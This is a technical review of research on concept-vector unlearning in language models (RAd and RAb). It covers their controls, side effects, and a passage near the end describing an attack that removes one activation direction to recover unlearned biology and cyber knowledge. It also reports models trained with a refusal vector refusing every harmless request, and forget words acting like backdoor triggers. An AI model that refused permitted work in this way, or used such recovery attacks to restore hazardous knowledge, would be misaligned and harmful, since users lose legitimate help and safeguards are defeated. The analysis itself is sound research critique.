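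The first of the two methods they use to test it is Representational Addition (RAd). With $h_\theta$ for the representation in the model under training and $h_{\text{ref}}$ for the one in the frozen copy, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RAd}}=\alpha_f\,\mathbb{E}_{x_f}\big\|h_\theta(x_f)-\big(h_{\text{ref}}(x_f)+c\,w\big)\big\|_2^2+\alpha_r\,\mathbb{E}_{x_r}\big\|h_\theta(x_r)-h_{\text{ref}}(x_r)\big\|_2^2$$

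The retain part is the familiar one. The forget part shifts each forget text's representation from its original position by the same amount $c$ in the same direction $w$.

In a two-dimensional example, the concept vector is $w=(0.6,\,0.8)$ and a forget text's activation is $(2,1)$. The activation's component along $w$ is $0.6\times2+0.8\times1=2$. With $c=10$, the target is $(2,1)+10\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(8,9)$, whose component along $w$ is 12. The component perpendicular to $w$ stays at 1. Before training, the text contributes its squared distance from the target, $10^2=100$, to the forget loss. If training moves the activation halfway to the target, the contribution falls to 25.

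For Zephyr-7B at layer 7, the coefficients range from 14 for the truthfulness vector to 23 for one of the sentiment vectors. Qwen2.5-7B, which the researchers used for mathematics problems, needed coefficients of 50 and 60. Activation vectors grow longer with depth, so the same effect requires a larger coefficient in later layers. For the truthfulness vector on Zephyr-7B, the coefficient rose to 35 at layer 15 and 2,600 at layer 30.

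These interventions are very large. When Dang and colleagues added a fixed random vector, the added part was about nine times as long as the original representation. The probe learned its direction from the ordinary range of activations, and RAd moves representations far beyond that range. Adding $c\,w$ raises the probe's score by $c\,\|v\|$, so in the two-dimensional example, with weights (3, 4), the score rises by 50 and the probe would classify any forget text as true with near certainty. This follows from the algebra, but behavioural experiments are needed to test whether the later layers also treat the result as very truthful text.

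### Subtracting the concept: RAb

Representational Ablation (RAb) uses the same loss with a different forget target:

$$h_{\text{ref}}(x_f)-c\,\big(w^\top h_{\text{ref}}(x_f)\big)\,w$$

The number in brackets is the text's own component along the concept. Since $w$ has length 1, the component of the target is

$$w^\top h_{\text{target}}=(1-c)\,w^\top h_{\text{ref}}(x_f)$$

With $c=1$, the component along $w$ is zero, so the representation no longer contains the concept to the extent that this one direction captures it. For the text at (2, 1), the target is $(2,1)-2\,(0.6,\,0.8)=(0.8,\,-0.6)$, which is perpendicular to $w$.

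RAb projects representations onto the null space of the concept vector (the set of vectors perpendicular to it) only when $c=1$, though Dang and colleagues describe the method as such a projection. In the truthfulness experiments they used $c=50$ for Zephyr-7B and $c=60$ for Mistral-7B, which makes the target's component along the concept vector −49 or −59 times the original. In their other layer-7 experiments, the coefficient ranges from 11 to 120 for the WMDP subjects and reaches 400 for unlearning news articles and 450 for unlearning the Harry Potter books. At such values RAb steers strongly in the opposite direction instead of removing the concept.

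A second example shows how odd this steering is. Suppose a text's component along the concept is −1, slightly against the concept, and its perpendicular component is 1.

| Target | Component of the text at (2, 1) | Component of the second text |
|---|---|---|
| Original representation | 2 | −1 |
| RAd, c = 10 | 12 | 9 |
| RAb, c = 1 | 0 | 0 |
| RAb, c = 50 | −98 | 49 |

RAd moves both texts toward the concept. RAb at $c=50$ moves the first text far away from the concept and the second far toward it. This widens the gap between the two texts from 3 to 147 and makes the concept easier to detect, whereas true ablation would have closed the gap.

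The zero point is also somewhat arbitrary. A logistic probe separates true from untrue at $v^\top h+b=0$, but RAb drops the threshold $b$ and uses $w^\top h=0$ as its zero point. A text that the probe classifies as untrue can therefore still have a positive component, and RAb would push it further toward "untrue". If nearly all the forget texts have components of the same sign, RAb would act much like RAd with a long vector in the opposite direction. Dang and colleagues do not report these signs.

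Reversing the concept vector does not change the RAb target, because replacing $w$ with $-w$ also changes the sign of the component along it, and the two minus signs cancel. For sentiment, Dang and colleagues list RAb with the negative-to-positive vector and RAb with the positive-to-negative vector as separate methods, but with equal coefficients their training targets are identical. Both used $c=120$ on Zephyr-7B, and the resulting models both scored 49.5 on MMLU and 35.4 on WMDP. Unlike RAd, RAb cannot make one model more cheerful and another gloomier by switching the sign of the vector.

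The search for a good coefficient also didn't always include true removal. When Dang and colleagues repeated the truthfulness experiment in deeper layers, they tried RAb coefficients from 200 to 250 at layer 15 and from 3,000 to 4,000 at layer 30, and settled on 210 and 3,200. Such large values may have been needed because removing a single component out of 4,096 would probably change most representations too little to make the model forget anything. But an experiment at $c=50$ tests the effect of reversing and magnifying a concept on the forget texts, so it can't establish what happens when the concept is absent.

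### The random vector as a control

To attribute a side effect to the concept, Dang and colleagues repeat each run with a random vector in place of $w$. This control would fail if the random vector happened to point along the concept, and they prove that this is unlikely. If $u$ is uniformly distributed over all directions in $d$ dimensions and $w$ is any fixed unit vector, then

$$P\big(|u^\top w|\le\epsilon\big)\ge1-2\exp\!\Big(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\Big)$$

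For Zephyr-7B, $d=4{,}096$. With $\epsilon=0.05$, the exponent is about −5.12, and the probability that the angle between the two vectors is between about 87 and 93 degrees is at least 98.8 per cent.

The proof uses Lévy's lemma, a standard result that a slowly changing function on a high-dimensional sphere is close to its average over nearly all of the sphere. The dot product with $w$ changes between any two points by no more than the distance between them, and its average is zero because every direction is as likely as its opposite.

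A random vector that is nearly perpendicular to a concept vector still contains a little of the concept. A typical cosine in 4,096 dimensions is about 1/64, so a random vector of length 16 has a component of roughly 0.25 along any given concept, compared with 16 for the concept vector itself. Models are also thought to pack many features into directions that are only almost perpendicular, which *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction (2025)* describes as superposition. A random vector would therefore contain a little of very many concepts, but it is still a good control for any one of them.

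The guarantee does not cover the random vectors that RMU uses. Their entries are all positive, so every draw points partly along the direction in which all entries are equal. These vectors can still be nearly perpendicular to a concept vector whose entries have mixed signs. But if a concept vector also pointed partly along that shared direction, every draw would point partly toward the concept, and repeating the control with new draws would not reveal the problem.

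Dang and colleagues do not state how they drew the vectors for their control runs. Their run with a vector redrawn at every step, which hardly lowered the WMDP score, offers a clue. If $u$ has length 1 and an average of zero, the expected forget loss for a text is

$$\mathbb{E}_u\big\|h_\theta-(h_{\text{ref}}+c\,u)\big\|_2^2=\|h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\|_2^2+c^2$$

The term $c^2$ is constant, so training minimises the distance to the original representation. The forget loss therefore acts as a second retain loss on the texts that the model was supposed to forget. If the vectors had entries between 0 and 1, their average would have a length of about 0.87, and redrawing them would have moved the forget texts almost as far as a fixed vector does. The model hardly forgot, so the vectors in this run probably had entries of both signs. Dang and colleagues also found that the cosines between random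 vectors and their concept vectors for truthfulness, sentiment and refusal were small and centred on zero.

The random-vector control is well matched for RAd, provided that it used the same coefficient, because a random vector and a concept vector push each forget text's representation equally far. It is not well matched for RAb, where the length of the push is $c$ times the representation's component along the vector. For a random vector, that component is typically only 1/64 of the representation's length, so at $c=50$ the push is about 0.8 times that length. This is less than a tenth of the relative push in the RAd run with a fixed random vector.

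Dang and colleagues argue that RAb with a random vector is unlikely to achieve effective unlearning because it removes components unrelated to concepts. Their results for Zephyr-7B fit a simpler explanation, that it moves the representations too little. The comparison below assumes that each control used the coefficient listed for its task.

| Task | Coefficient c | Typical random push, relative to original length | WMDP, random vector | WMDP, concept vector |
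|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 40 | 0.6 | 52.1 | 36.8 |
| Truthfulness | 50 | 0.8 | 50.2 | 32.9 |
| French | 68 | 1.1 | 47.9 | 33.3 |
| Stereotyping | 90 | 1.4 | 43.8 | 29.8 |
| Sentiment | 120 | 1.9 | 37.7 | 35.4 |

With a random vector, the model forgets more as the coefficient increases, and at the sentiment setting it forgets nearly as much as with the concept vector. So when RAb changes behaviour with a concept vector but not with a random one, the difference could come from the concept or from how far the representations moved. A fair control would use a separate coefficient for the random vector, chosen so that both runs moved the representations of the forget texts equally far, but Dang and colleagues list no separate coefficients for their controls.

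## Changes in what the model can do: following unstated instructions and solving mathematics problems

A vector for truthfulness or sentiment is meant to change how a model answers. Dang and colleagues also tried vectors that represent an instruction, such as "name the capital of this country", to test whether unlearning can make a model perform tasks it otherwise fails.

### Tasks as vectors

Language models can pick up a task from examples. Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model will answer "Yellow" without being told the rule. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, proposed that the model condenses the examples into one internal vector, the task vector, which its later layers apply to the new word.

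To test this, they ran a model on some examples followed by a dummy word such as "Plum", and saved the activation at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They then gave the model a new word and an arrow, without examples, and replaced the arrow's activation with the saved one. Using a dummy word in the first run kept information about the new word out of the saved activation. Across 18 simple tasks, the models kept about 80 to 90 per cent of the accuracy they reached with examples. Without the saved activation or examples, accuracy was only 10 to 20 per cent.

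A task vector can also override the task shown in the prompt. In one test, Hendel and colleagues gave a model examples in which the answer was the last item of a list and inserted the vector for "first item". The model returned the first item 78 per cent of the time.

All of these tasks had one-token answers. Hendel and colleagues left open whether the idea extends to longer answers or to arithmetic reasoning, and both matter for the mathematics experiments below.

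Dang and colleagues cite this work for the claim that a model forms a task vector from an instruction, but its vectors came from examples. Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) compared vectors from instructions with vectors from examples in *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?* The instruction vectors raised accuracy without a prompt from below 20 per cent to above 50 per cent in the best models, but they came from mostly different parts of the network than the example vectors. Of the 20 attention heads (the units within an attention block) that mattered most for each kind of prompt, the two kinds shared seven in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and four in an 8-billion-parameter one. A single task can therefore have more than one vector, depending on how the user states it.

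### Making an instruction vector

For the country-to-capital task, Dang and colleagues put each country into two templates. For Japan, the first reads "Text: Japan" with "Label:" on the next line, and the second replaces "Label:" with "Capital:". A probe that separates the two kinds of prompt gives the instruction vector, which RAd uses like any other concept vector.

The vector may capture less than its name suggests. Each token's activation depends only on that token and earlier ones, so "Text: Japan" contributes the same activations to the averaged representation in both templates. The difference comes entirely from the last word and its colon, and the probe largely learns to detect "Capital" instead of "Label". The vector could act as an instruction, or it could simply make words associated with capitals more likely. These two effects would look alike when the prompt is just a country's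 name.

The vector also contains no answers. The prompts stop at the colon, so the probe never processes "Tokyo" as the completion for Japan. The test uses inputs that the probe was not trained on.

### Four short tasks

The other three tasks are giving a word's opposite, putting a verb into the past tense and naming the language that a person speaks. All test prompts use the uninformative "Label:" template, and an answer counts as correct only if it exactly matches the expected one.

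| Task and model | Base model, "Label:" | Random vector, "Label:" | Matching vector, "Label:" | Base model, instruction given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, Zephyr-7B | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 91.5 |
| Capital, Mistral-7B | 11.9 | 7.7 | 70.4 | 91.5 |
| Antonym, Zephyr-7B | 6.1 | 14.6 | 39.0 | 74.4 |
| Antonym, Mistral-7B | 1.2 | 14.6 | 30.5 | 59.7 |
| Past tense, Zephyr-7B | 1.8 | 1.6 | 27.2 | 83.4 |
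| Past tense, Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 28.4 | 72.1 |
| Language, Zephyr-7B | 12.7 | 9.7 | 43.5 | 83.7 |
| Language, Mistral-7B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 7.8 | 80.3 |

The matching vector raised accuracy in all eight cases and beat the random vector in each. The models also unlearned the targeted knowledge, with WMDP scores between 24.5 and 27.4. For capitals, the vector closed about two-thirds of the gap between the bare prompt and the proper instruction on Zephyr-7B, and nearly three-quarters on Mistral-7B. It closed between 30 and 40 per cent of the gap for the past tense, and only a tenth for Mistral-7B's language task. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) counts a task vector as successfully formed only if it both beats the bare prompt and comes close to the accuracy of a full prompt. All eight runs meet the first condition, and the capitals runs come closest to meeting the second.

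Part of the gain in antonym accuracy is not specific to antonyms, because a random vector also raised accuracy, to 14.6 per cent on both models. That rise accounts for a quarter of the apparent gain on Zephyr-7B and nearly half on Mistral-7B, although Dang and colleagues write that the random vector made no significant difference. However, the test probably has only about 80 questions, since its scores move in steps of about 1.2 points, and Zephyr-7B's rise from 6.1 to 14.6 per cent with the random vector would amount to seven more right answers.

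Their results contradict their further claim that the capital vector leaves unrelated tasks unaffected. Zephyr-7B trained with the capital vector went from 6.1 to 0.0 on antonyms. Every non-matching vector also lowered accuracy on capitals. Zephyr-7B's fell from 24.6 to 8.4 with the antonym vector, 2.1 with the past-tense vector and 0.7 with the language vector, and Mistral-7B's fell from 11.9 to between 0.0 and 5.6. The capital task is the best place to look for harm because many of the other scores started near zero and could hardly fall.

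The harm may come partly from the vector working as intended. "Label:" doesn't specify a task, and a base model given a country's name sometimes answers with the capital. A model steered toward naming languages would answer "Japanese" for Japan, which the capital test marks as wrong. In that case, the score would fall even though the model still knew the capitals. This can't be the whole explanation, because the random vector, which represents no task, also cut Zephyr-7B's score to 11.2.

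Dang and colleagues report scores for the retrained models only with "Label:", so they don't show how the models respond to a clear instruction. If a model trained with the capital vector still produced opposites after "Antonym:", the change would affect only vague prompts. If it answered with capitals, the training would have damaged its ability to follow instructions. The list experiment of Hendel and colleagues suggests that this could happen.

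### What one vector can carry

The four tasks are of a kind that single vectors are known to handle. Dong, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*, argue that a task vector acts like one example blended from all the examples in the prompt. In a simplified transformer, an example that pairs an input $x_v$ with an output $y_v$ leads the model to treat a new input $x$ as

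$$Wx=y_v\,(x_v^\top x)$$

so every output is a multiple of $y_v$. Suppose a task has to work in both directions, turning $x$ into $y$ and $y$ into $x$. Then both are multiples of $y_v$, which means that $y=kx$ and $x=ky$ for some number $k$. It follows that $k^2=1$, so $y$ can only be $x$ or $-x$.

They tested the prediction on Llama-7B. With ten examples in the prompt, the model switched the case of letters perfectly in both directions. The task vector scored 91 per cent from lower to upper case and 99 per cent from upper to lower, but 55 per cent when the test mixed the two, because it produced the right letter but got the case right only about half the time. The exceptions were copying, where $y=x$, at 98 per cent, and antonyms, where $y$ is roughly $-x$, at 73 per cent.

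The experiment is better evidence than the algebra because the formula, taken literally, would also place Paris and Tokyo on the same line, so a single vector would fail at capitals too. Real models succeed at capitals because they already store them and need only a signal of which fact to retrieve. A vector of this kind can select a stored fact but has little capacity to encode a procedure.

Work on harder tasks supports the same conclusion, though less firmly. In *Assessing the Limits of In-Context Learning beyond Functions using Partially Ordered Relation* (2025), task vectors for ordering relations formed distinct clusters when the problems were simple, but the clusters merged as the problems became more complex. The evidence is two-dimensional plots of high-dimensional vectors, which can mislead.

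To improve multi-step reasoning, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *CoT Vectors*, took the difference between a model's activations with and without a written chain of thought (the intermediate steps of a solution). Adding this vector while the model ran improved accuracy by an average of 2.4 points on one model and 1.1 on another. The effect depended heavily on the layer. Adding the vector at early or late layers helped, but at middle layers, where steering usually works best on simpler tasks, it had little effect or lowered accuracy. Average accuracy over all layers was below the baseline. The gains are small partly because the baseline prompt already told the model to think step by step, so the vector could add only what the prompt had missed.

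### Mathematics problems

Dang and colleagues compared their vectors with an easier baseline, a model that receives only the question and the word "Answer:". They used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics word problems, and GSM+, which alters such problems to make them harder to solve by habit. The chain-of-thought vector separates the plain prompt from one that ends with "Let's think step by step." The five-example vector separates it from a prompt that begins with five sample problems. The researchers derived both vectors from GSM8K training problems and reused them unchanged for GSM+.

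| Model and prompt | GSM8K | GSM+ | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, plain prompt | 15.8 | 10.5 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Zephyr-7B, "step by step" | 18.8 | 12.1 | same model | same model |
| Zephyr-7B, five examples | 34.2 | 19.8 | same model | same model |
| RAd, random vector, plain prompt | 15.1 | 10.3 | 54.2 | 25.3 |
| RAd, chain-of-thought vector, plain prompt | 17.4 | 10.4 | 55.0 | 25.9 |
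| RAd, five-example vector, plain prompt | 17.0 | 10.5 | 54.7 | 26.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, plain prompt | 10.1 | 10.8 | 71.8 | 64.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "step by step" | 36.4 | 11.4 | same model | same model |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | 81.8 | 59.4 | same model | same model |
| RAd, random vector, plain prompt | 6.8 | 6.9 | 69.0 | 58.8 |
| RAd, chain-of-thought vector, plain prompt | 21.5 | 20.7 | 62.8 | 42.6 |
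| RAd, five-example vector, plain prompt | 47.2 | 34.6 | 58.7 | 41.6 |

Zephyr-7B hardly changed. Its largest gain was 1.6 points, on GSM8K, which is within the range of chance for 1,319 test problems. The five-example vector raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 10.1 to 47.2 per cent, about halfway to its score with five actual examples, and its score on GSM+ also improved.

Qwen2.5-7B lost a large share of its above-chance MMLU score, 19 per cent with the chain-of-thought vector and 28 per cent with the five-example vector. It also kept much of the hazardous knowledge, since its WMDP score stayed above 41. The full hypothesis predicts forgetting, preserved knowledge and a side effect together, and no mathematics run in the paper achieves all three. The Qwen runs fail on the first two, while the Zephyr runs forget well but show no clear side effect.

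Dang and colleagues conclude that the effect depends on how well the base model reasons. This is plausible, since Zephyr-7B reaches only 34.2 per cent even with five examples. But the two models also had very different training settings. The retain weight was 1,200 for Zephyr-7B and only 1 for Qwen2.5-7B, and Qwen2.5-7B also had much larger coefficients. A weak retain term does less to stop a change from spreading to other prompts, and it would also explain the large loss on MMLU. Running Zephyr-7B with a low retain weight would help separate the two explanations.

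The random control for Qwen2.5-7B is also weak, because it left the model largely intact. The random vector lowered WMDP by 5.6 points, while the other two lowered it by more than 20. This difference in disruption is unlikely to explain the gain, because more disruption normally makes a model worse at mathematics, and even the random vector lowered the GSM8K score.

The form of the answers may have improved more than the reasoning. With the plain prompt, Qwen2.5-7B scores slightly higher on GSM+ than on GSM8K, although GSM+ is the harder test, and adding "step by step" raises the score by 26 points on one and less than 1 on the other. This pattern is hard to explain by mathematical ability. A grading program has to find the final number in the model's output, so a model that solves the problem but presents the result in an unexpected way, or stops too early, may score nothing. Five worked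 examples show the model a usable form. Dang and colleagues do not report how many of the plain-prompt failures were arithmetic errors.

### Suppressing the benefit of a prompt

RAb, which subtracts a multiple of the concept, had the opposite effect. Here the researchers gave the retrained models the helpful prompts and measured how much of the benefit remained.

| Model and prompt | GSM8K, plain prompt, base model | GSM8K, helpful prompt, base model | GSM8K, helpful prompt, after RAb |
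|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, "step by step" | 15.8 | 18.8 | 3.3 |
| Zephyr-7B, five examples | 15.8 | 34.2 | 23.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, "step by step" | 10.1 | 36.4 | 1.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, five examples | 10.1 | 81.8 | 1.4 |

If RAb only made a model insensitive to the instruction, its score should fall only to the plain-prompt level. Zephyr-7B with five examples behaves roughly like this, losing a little over half of the benefit. The other three models fall far below the plain-prompt level, so they have lost more than the benefit of the prompt. The two Qwen models still score 54.0 and 57.1 on MMLU, so they can choose among four letters. Writing a solution of several sentences is harder, and a model that can no longer produce long coherent text would show this combination of scores.

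The control is inconclusive because Dang and colleagues tested RAb with a random vector only on the plain prompt. With the random vector, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.7 on GSM8K, close to the base model's 10.1, but it is unknown whether it would still reach 81.8 with five examples. As in the other RAb controls, the random vector barely altered the model, leaving WMDP at 61.4. The results show that RAb can destroy performance on mathematics problems, but they are weak evidence that it does so by removing an instruction.

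### Eliciting a skill or adding one

Dang and colleagues call the gains "capabilities", which could suggest that the models learned something new. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, distinguish training that elicits a capability the model already has from training that teaches one it lacks. They point out that a model can start from the same score in both cases, because failing a task doesn't show whether the capability is hidden or absent. They also distinguish both from learning a format, which can improve scores early in training without changing what the model is capable of.

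To measure how much a model learns, they add up its surprise at each correct answer just before it trains on that answer, and subtract what the finished model would still find surprising:

$$\text{EDL}=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[\ell(\theta_{i-1};x_i,y_i)-L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the number of bits needed to encode answer $y_i$ to question $x_i$ with the model at that step, and $L_{\text{test}}(\theta^*)$ is the average number of bits the final model needs per answer to new questions. If the first two of ten answers take 5 bits each, the other eight take 1 bit each, and the final model averages 1 bit, the excess is 8 bits. A latent capability may need very little of this information to surface, whereas a new one has to come from the data.

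This measure does not apply directly to RAd because its loss contains no answers to the side task, but the absence of answers is itself an argument for elicitation. The model trains on biology papers, code and Wikipedia articles, and its only training signal about capitals or arithmetic is one fixed direction computed from prompts. A single direction cannot contain the capitals of countries that were not in the probe's data, and the phrase "Let's think step by step" contains no mathematics.

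The scores support the same conclusion. In all eight short-task cases, the base model did better with a plain instruction than the retrained model did without one. Qwen2.5-7B solved 81.8 per cent of GSM8K before unlearning and at most 47.2 per cent afterwards. On GSM+, the chain-of-thought vector gave 20.7 per cent, compared with 11.4 per cent for the base model using the prompt the vector came from. But the same base model reached 59.4 per cent with five examples, so it already had the skill and that prompt had failed to bring it out.

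None of these runs scored higher than the base model can with a good prompt, so none showed a new capability. After RAd, the model does by default, though less well, something it could already do when asked.

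## Why the change reaches prompts outside the forget set

RAd and RAb train on biology papers, code repositories and Wikipedia articles, but they change how a model handles other kinds of prompts too. Dang and colleagues found that after RAd with a refusal vector, Llama-3-8B refused every harmless everyday request in their test, up from 3.8 per cent. With a positive-sentiment vector, Zephyr-7B classified 45 per cent of negative film reviews as positive, up from 13 per cent. Dang and colleagues document this spread but don't propose a mechanism for it.

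### One set of weights for every prompt

The three matrices that RAd trains process every prompt, so a change made for virology papers can also alter how the model processes film reviews. This likely mechanism is inferred from the training set-up, and nobody has yet tested it directly. Some algebra shows the direction of the change in processing.

At layer 7, the representation of a text is $h=Wa$, where $a$ is the MLP's 14,336 intermediate numbers and $W$ is the down-projection. When training starts, every forget text is exactly $c\,w$ away from its RAd target. The gradient of the forget loss with respect to $W$ is then

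$$\nabla_W\mathcal{L}=-2c\,w\,\bar a_f^{\top}$$

where $\bar a_f$ is the average of $a$ over the forget texts. The retain loss contributes nothing yet, because the model is still identical to its frozen copy. One step of plain gradient descent with learning rate $s$ therefore changes the representation of any prompt $x$ by

$$\Delta h(x)=2sc\,\big(\bar a_f^{\top}a(x)\big)\,w$$

The change always lies along the concept vector, and its size is proportional to how much the prompt's activations overlap with those of the average forget text. If a film review's activations overlap 40 per cent as much as a typical virology paper's do, they move 40 per cent as far.

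From the second step on, the retain loss pulls the activations for Wikipedia articles back towards their original values. It has no direct effect on those for questions, instructions or chat, which are in neither set. Training can therefore keep both losses low by shifting the activations for almost any text that does not resemble an encyclopaedia article. The actual shift will follow the algebra only approximately, because training also changes layers 5 and 6 and the optimiser, AdamW, rescales the update to each weight.

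The change RAb makes may spread even more easily. Its target for a forget text is $(I-c\,ww^\top)Wa$, so replacing $W$ with $(I-c\,ww^\top)W$ would fit the forget loss perfectly without the model recognising the topic. This edit would affect every prompt, and only the retain loss penalises it. In most RAb runs the retain loss has a weight of 20, compared with 1,200 for RAd.

The best evidence for a shared shift comes from an attack that Dang and colleagues ran on their own models. They took the average difference between the unlearned and base models' activations on biology texts, and removed that single direction from the unlearned model. For Zephyr-7B trained with the truthfulness vector, accuracy rose from 29.7 to 62.8 per cent on WMDP biology and from 26.2 to 40.1 on cybersecurity. MMLU accuracy also rose, from 54.9 to 57.6, recovering about three-quarters of the drop caused by unlearning.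 The model trained with the refusal vector recovered nearly all of its MMLU drop, rising from 51.7 to 58.1. Removing a direction estimated from biology texts should not restore general knowledge unless training had also shifted the activations for MMLU questions along that direction.

Dang and colleagues did not repeat the side tasks after removing this direction. If the spread works as described, the refusals of harmless requests should largely disappear too.

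A more direct test would measure how much unlearning shifts the component along $w$ for film reviews, everyday requests and arithmetic problems. The shift should be close to $c$ for forget texts, close to zero for Wikipedia articles and in between for the side tasks, and the prompts with the largest shifts should show the largest changes in behaviour. Dang and colleagues report how far representations moved for WMDP only. Another test would add ordinary instructions to the retain set. If the shift on instructions vanished while the refusals continued, this explanation would be wrong.

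### Forget words as accidental triggers

Some of the same researchers had already found that unlearning affects ordinary questions that contain a word from the forget set. In *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations*, Dang, Hoang and colleagues (2025) replaced a wrong answer in MMLU questions with "SARS-CoV-2", a frequent term in the biology forget set. Accuracy was 19.0 per cent lower than the base model's after RMU, 30.2 per cent lower after Adaptive RMU, and 20.8 per cent lower after a method whose target has the same form as that of RAd with a random vector. The replacement should, if anything, have made the questions easier, because "SARS-CoV-2" is usually an absurd answer.

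They compare this to a backdoor attack, in which someone trains a model to misbehave whenever a chosen trigger appears in the input. Unlearning trains the model to link words in the forget set to the target vector, so these words become unintended triggers. A larger coefficient made the problem worse, as expected if the trigger moves a question's representation toward the target.

The effect also occurs with methods that train on output probabilities, such as NPO and DPO. These lost 43.3 per cent on average, compared with 23.3 per cent for the three misdirection methods. A concept vector may add a consistent direction to the disturbance.

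Film reviews seldom contain forget words such as "coronavirus", so triggers in this narrow sense cannot explain most of the side effects. But the two accounts are compatible if forget words overlap most with the forget texts and other prompts overlap less. In that case, inserting "SARS-CoV-2" into an everyday request should make a model trained with the refusal vector more likely to refuse, though neither paper reports testing this.

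The proposed remedy, Random Noise Augmentation (RNA), adds a little fresh Gaussian noise to the frozen model's representations of retain texts, which serve as training targets. It recovered an average of 66.3 per cent of the lost accuracy for misdirection methods, but only 34.2 per cent for RMU. WMDP and ordinary MMLU scores stayed about the same. Too much noise lowered accuracy again.

The theory behind RNA is weaker than these results. It assumes that a forget word adds random noise with variance $\eta$ to a question's representation and that RNA adds noise with variance $\nu$. The probability that RNA cancels the harm is then approximately

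$$P\approx\frac12-\frac1\pi\arctan\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\eta/\nu}}{1+\rho}\right)$$

where $\rho$ is the ratio of the loss's sensitivity with the forget word to its sensitivity without it. If $\eta=\nu$ and $\rho=1$, the probability is 0.35, and no setting can raise it above one half. That is hard to square with the paper's claim that RNA improves robustness "with high probability".

The assumption that a forget word adds noise centred on zero also conflicts with the backdoor account, which predicts a push toward one fixed target. In misdirection methods, if the noise enters at the layer where the retain loss is measured, it adds only a constant to the average loss, just as redrawing RAd's random vector at every step does, so it doesn't change which weights minimise that loss. The improvement probably comes from noisier training steps, which may make it harder for the model to learn a sharp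 response to particular words. In the 2025 paper, Dang and colleagues applied RNA only with random targets, so we don't know how it changes the side effects of using a concept vector.

### Steering while the model runs

If RAd moves ordinary prompts part of the way along a concept vector, adding that vector while the model runs should produce the same side effect. In *Beyond forgetting*, Dang and colleagues tested this with the truthfulness vector on Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B, without changing any weights. TruthfulQA scores rose steadily with the steering coefficient. MMLU and WMDP scores either stayed flat or fell together, so no setting removed hazardous knowledge while preserving the rest.

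The lack of selective forgetting is unsurprising, since this kind of steering adds the same vector to every prompt. A vector long enough to suppress knowledge of virology also suppresses knowledge of history. RAd trains the model to apply the full shift to forget texts and as little as possible to Wikipedia articles, so other prompts receive an intermediate shift.

On this view, RAd is steering built into the weights, with a learned condition that determines its strength. The comparison needed to establish this is missing. One could find the inference-time steering coefficient that gives the same TruthfulQA gain as RAd, then check whether RAd shifts the representations of those questions by the same amount. A close match would mean that the side effect is ordinary weak steering.

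Conditional steering, which adds a vector only when a prompt's activations meet some condition, would be a fairer comparison for RAd. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) tested it on three models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. When models were steered to comply with harmful requests, the condition reduced unwanted changes elsewhere without weakening the intended effect. It worked poorly for reducing bias, probably because the bias prompts resembled the harmless instructions used to set the condition, so the vector switched on too often. RAd's learned condition could misfire for the same reason, since its training covers only a narrow range of harmless text.

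Other work on fine-tuning has linked changes in the weights to shifts along concept directions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback (2025)* describes persona vectors, directions for personality traits that researchers extract automatically from written descriptions of the traits. Developers can subtract such a vector while the model runs to suppress a trait that fine-tuning has introduced. They can also add the vector during fine-tuning, so that the model can fit the training data without shifting along that direction and the trait does not enter the weights.

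The algebra shows that RAd does the reverse. If the developer added $c\,w$ to the model's activations on forget texts during training, the forget loss would become

$$\big\|(h_\theta+c\,w)-(h_{\text{ref}}+c\,w)\big\|_2^2=\|h_\theta-h_{\text{ref}}\|_2^2$$

and would be zero from the start. The model would learn nothing, because the shift would already be there. RAd withholds the vector, so the weights have to produce the shift themselves. They keep producing it after training ends, on any prompt that sets it off.

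### The method, the layer and the probe

The side effect also occurs with RMU, which sends forget texts to a fixed point, whereas RAd shifts each from its own position. Dang and colleagues put the truthfulness vector into both methods and tested the models on MC2, a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA that allows several right answers. RMU raised Zephyr-7B's score by 1.1 points and Mistral-7B's by 3.7, compared with 0.1 and 1.1 with its usual random vector. RAd raised both models' scores by 7.3 points.

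These figures may reflect the length of the push more than the method. The paper gives a coefficient of 6.5 for RMU, but 14 for RAd with the truthfulness vector on Zephyr-7B and 19 on Mistral-7B. If RMU kept its usual coefficient in this comparison, its target was less than half as far along the concept vector as RAd's. RMU still brought Zephyr-7B down to 24.9 on WMDP, lower than RAd's 28.2, so a push can evidently be long enough for complete forgetting but too short to produce a clear side effect.

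Depth matters as well. The results below are for Zephyr-7B with RAd, and MC1 is the version of TruthfulQA in which each question has only one right answer.

| Layer and target vector | MC1 | MC2 | MMLU | WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 55.0 | 58.4 | 54.4 |
| Layer 7, random | 38.4 | 55.9 | 55.9 | 25.6 |
| Layer 7, truthfulness | 44.9 | 62.3 | 54.9 | 28.2 |
| Layer 15, random | 37.8 | 54.3 | 55.5 | 29.9 |
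| Layer 15, truthfulness | 42.0 | 57.2 | 55.6 | 30.1 |
| Layer 30, random | 40.4 | 56.1 | 58.7 | 47.9 |
| Layer 30, truthfulness | 38.4 | 56.2 | 57.2 | 32.0 |

Dang and colleagues conclude that the effect persists at layer 15 and weakens at layer 30, but even at layer 15 the evidence is mixed. The truthfulness vector helped with multiple choice there, but when the model wrote its own answers, the random vector raised all four measures of word overlap with reference answers more than the truthfulness vector did. At layer 30, the truthfulness vector had no advantage over the random one on either multiple-choice test.

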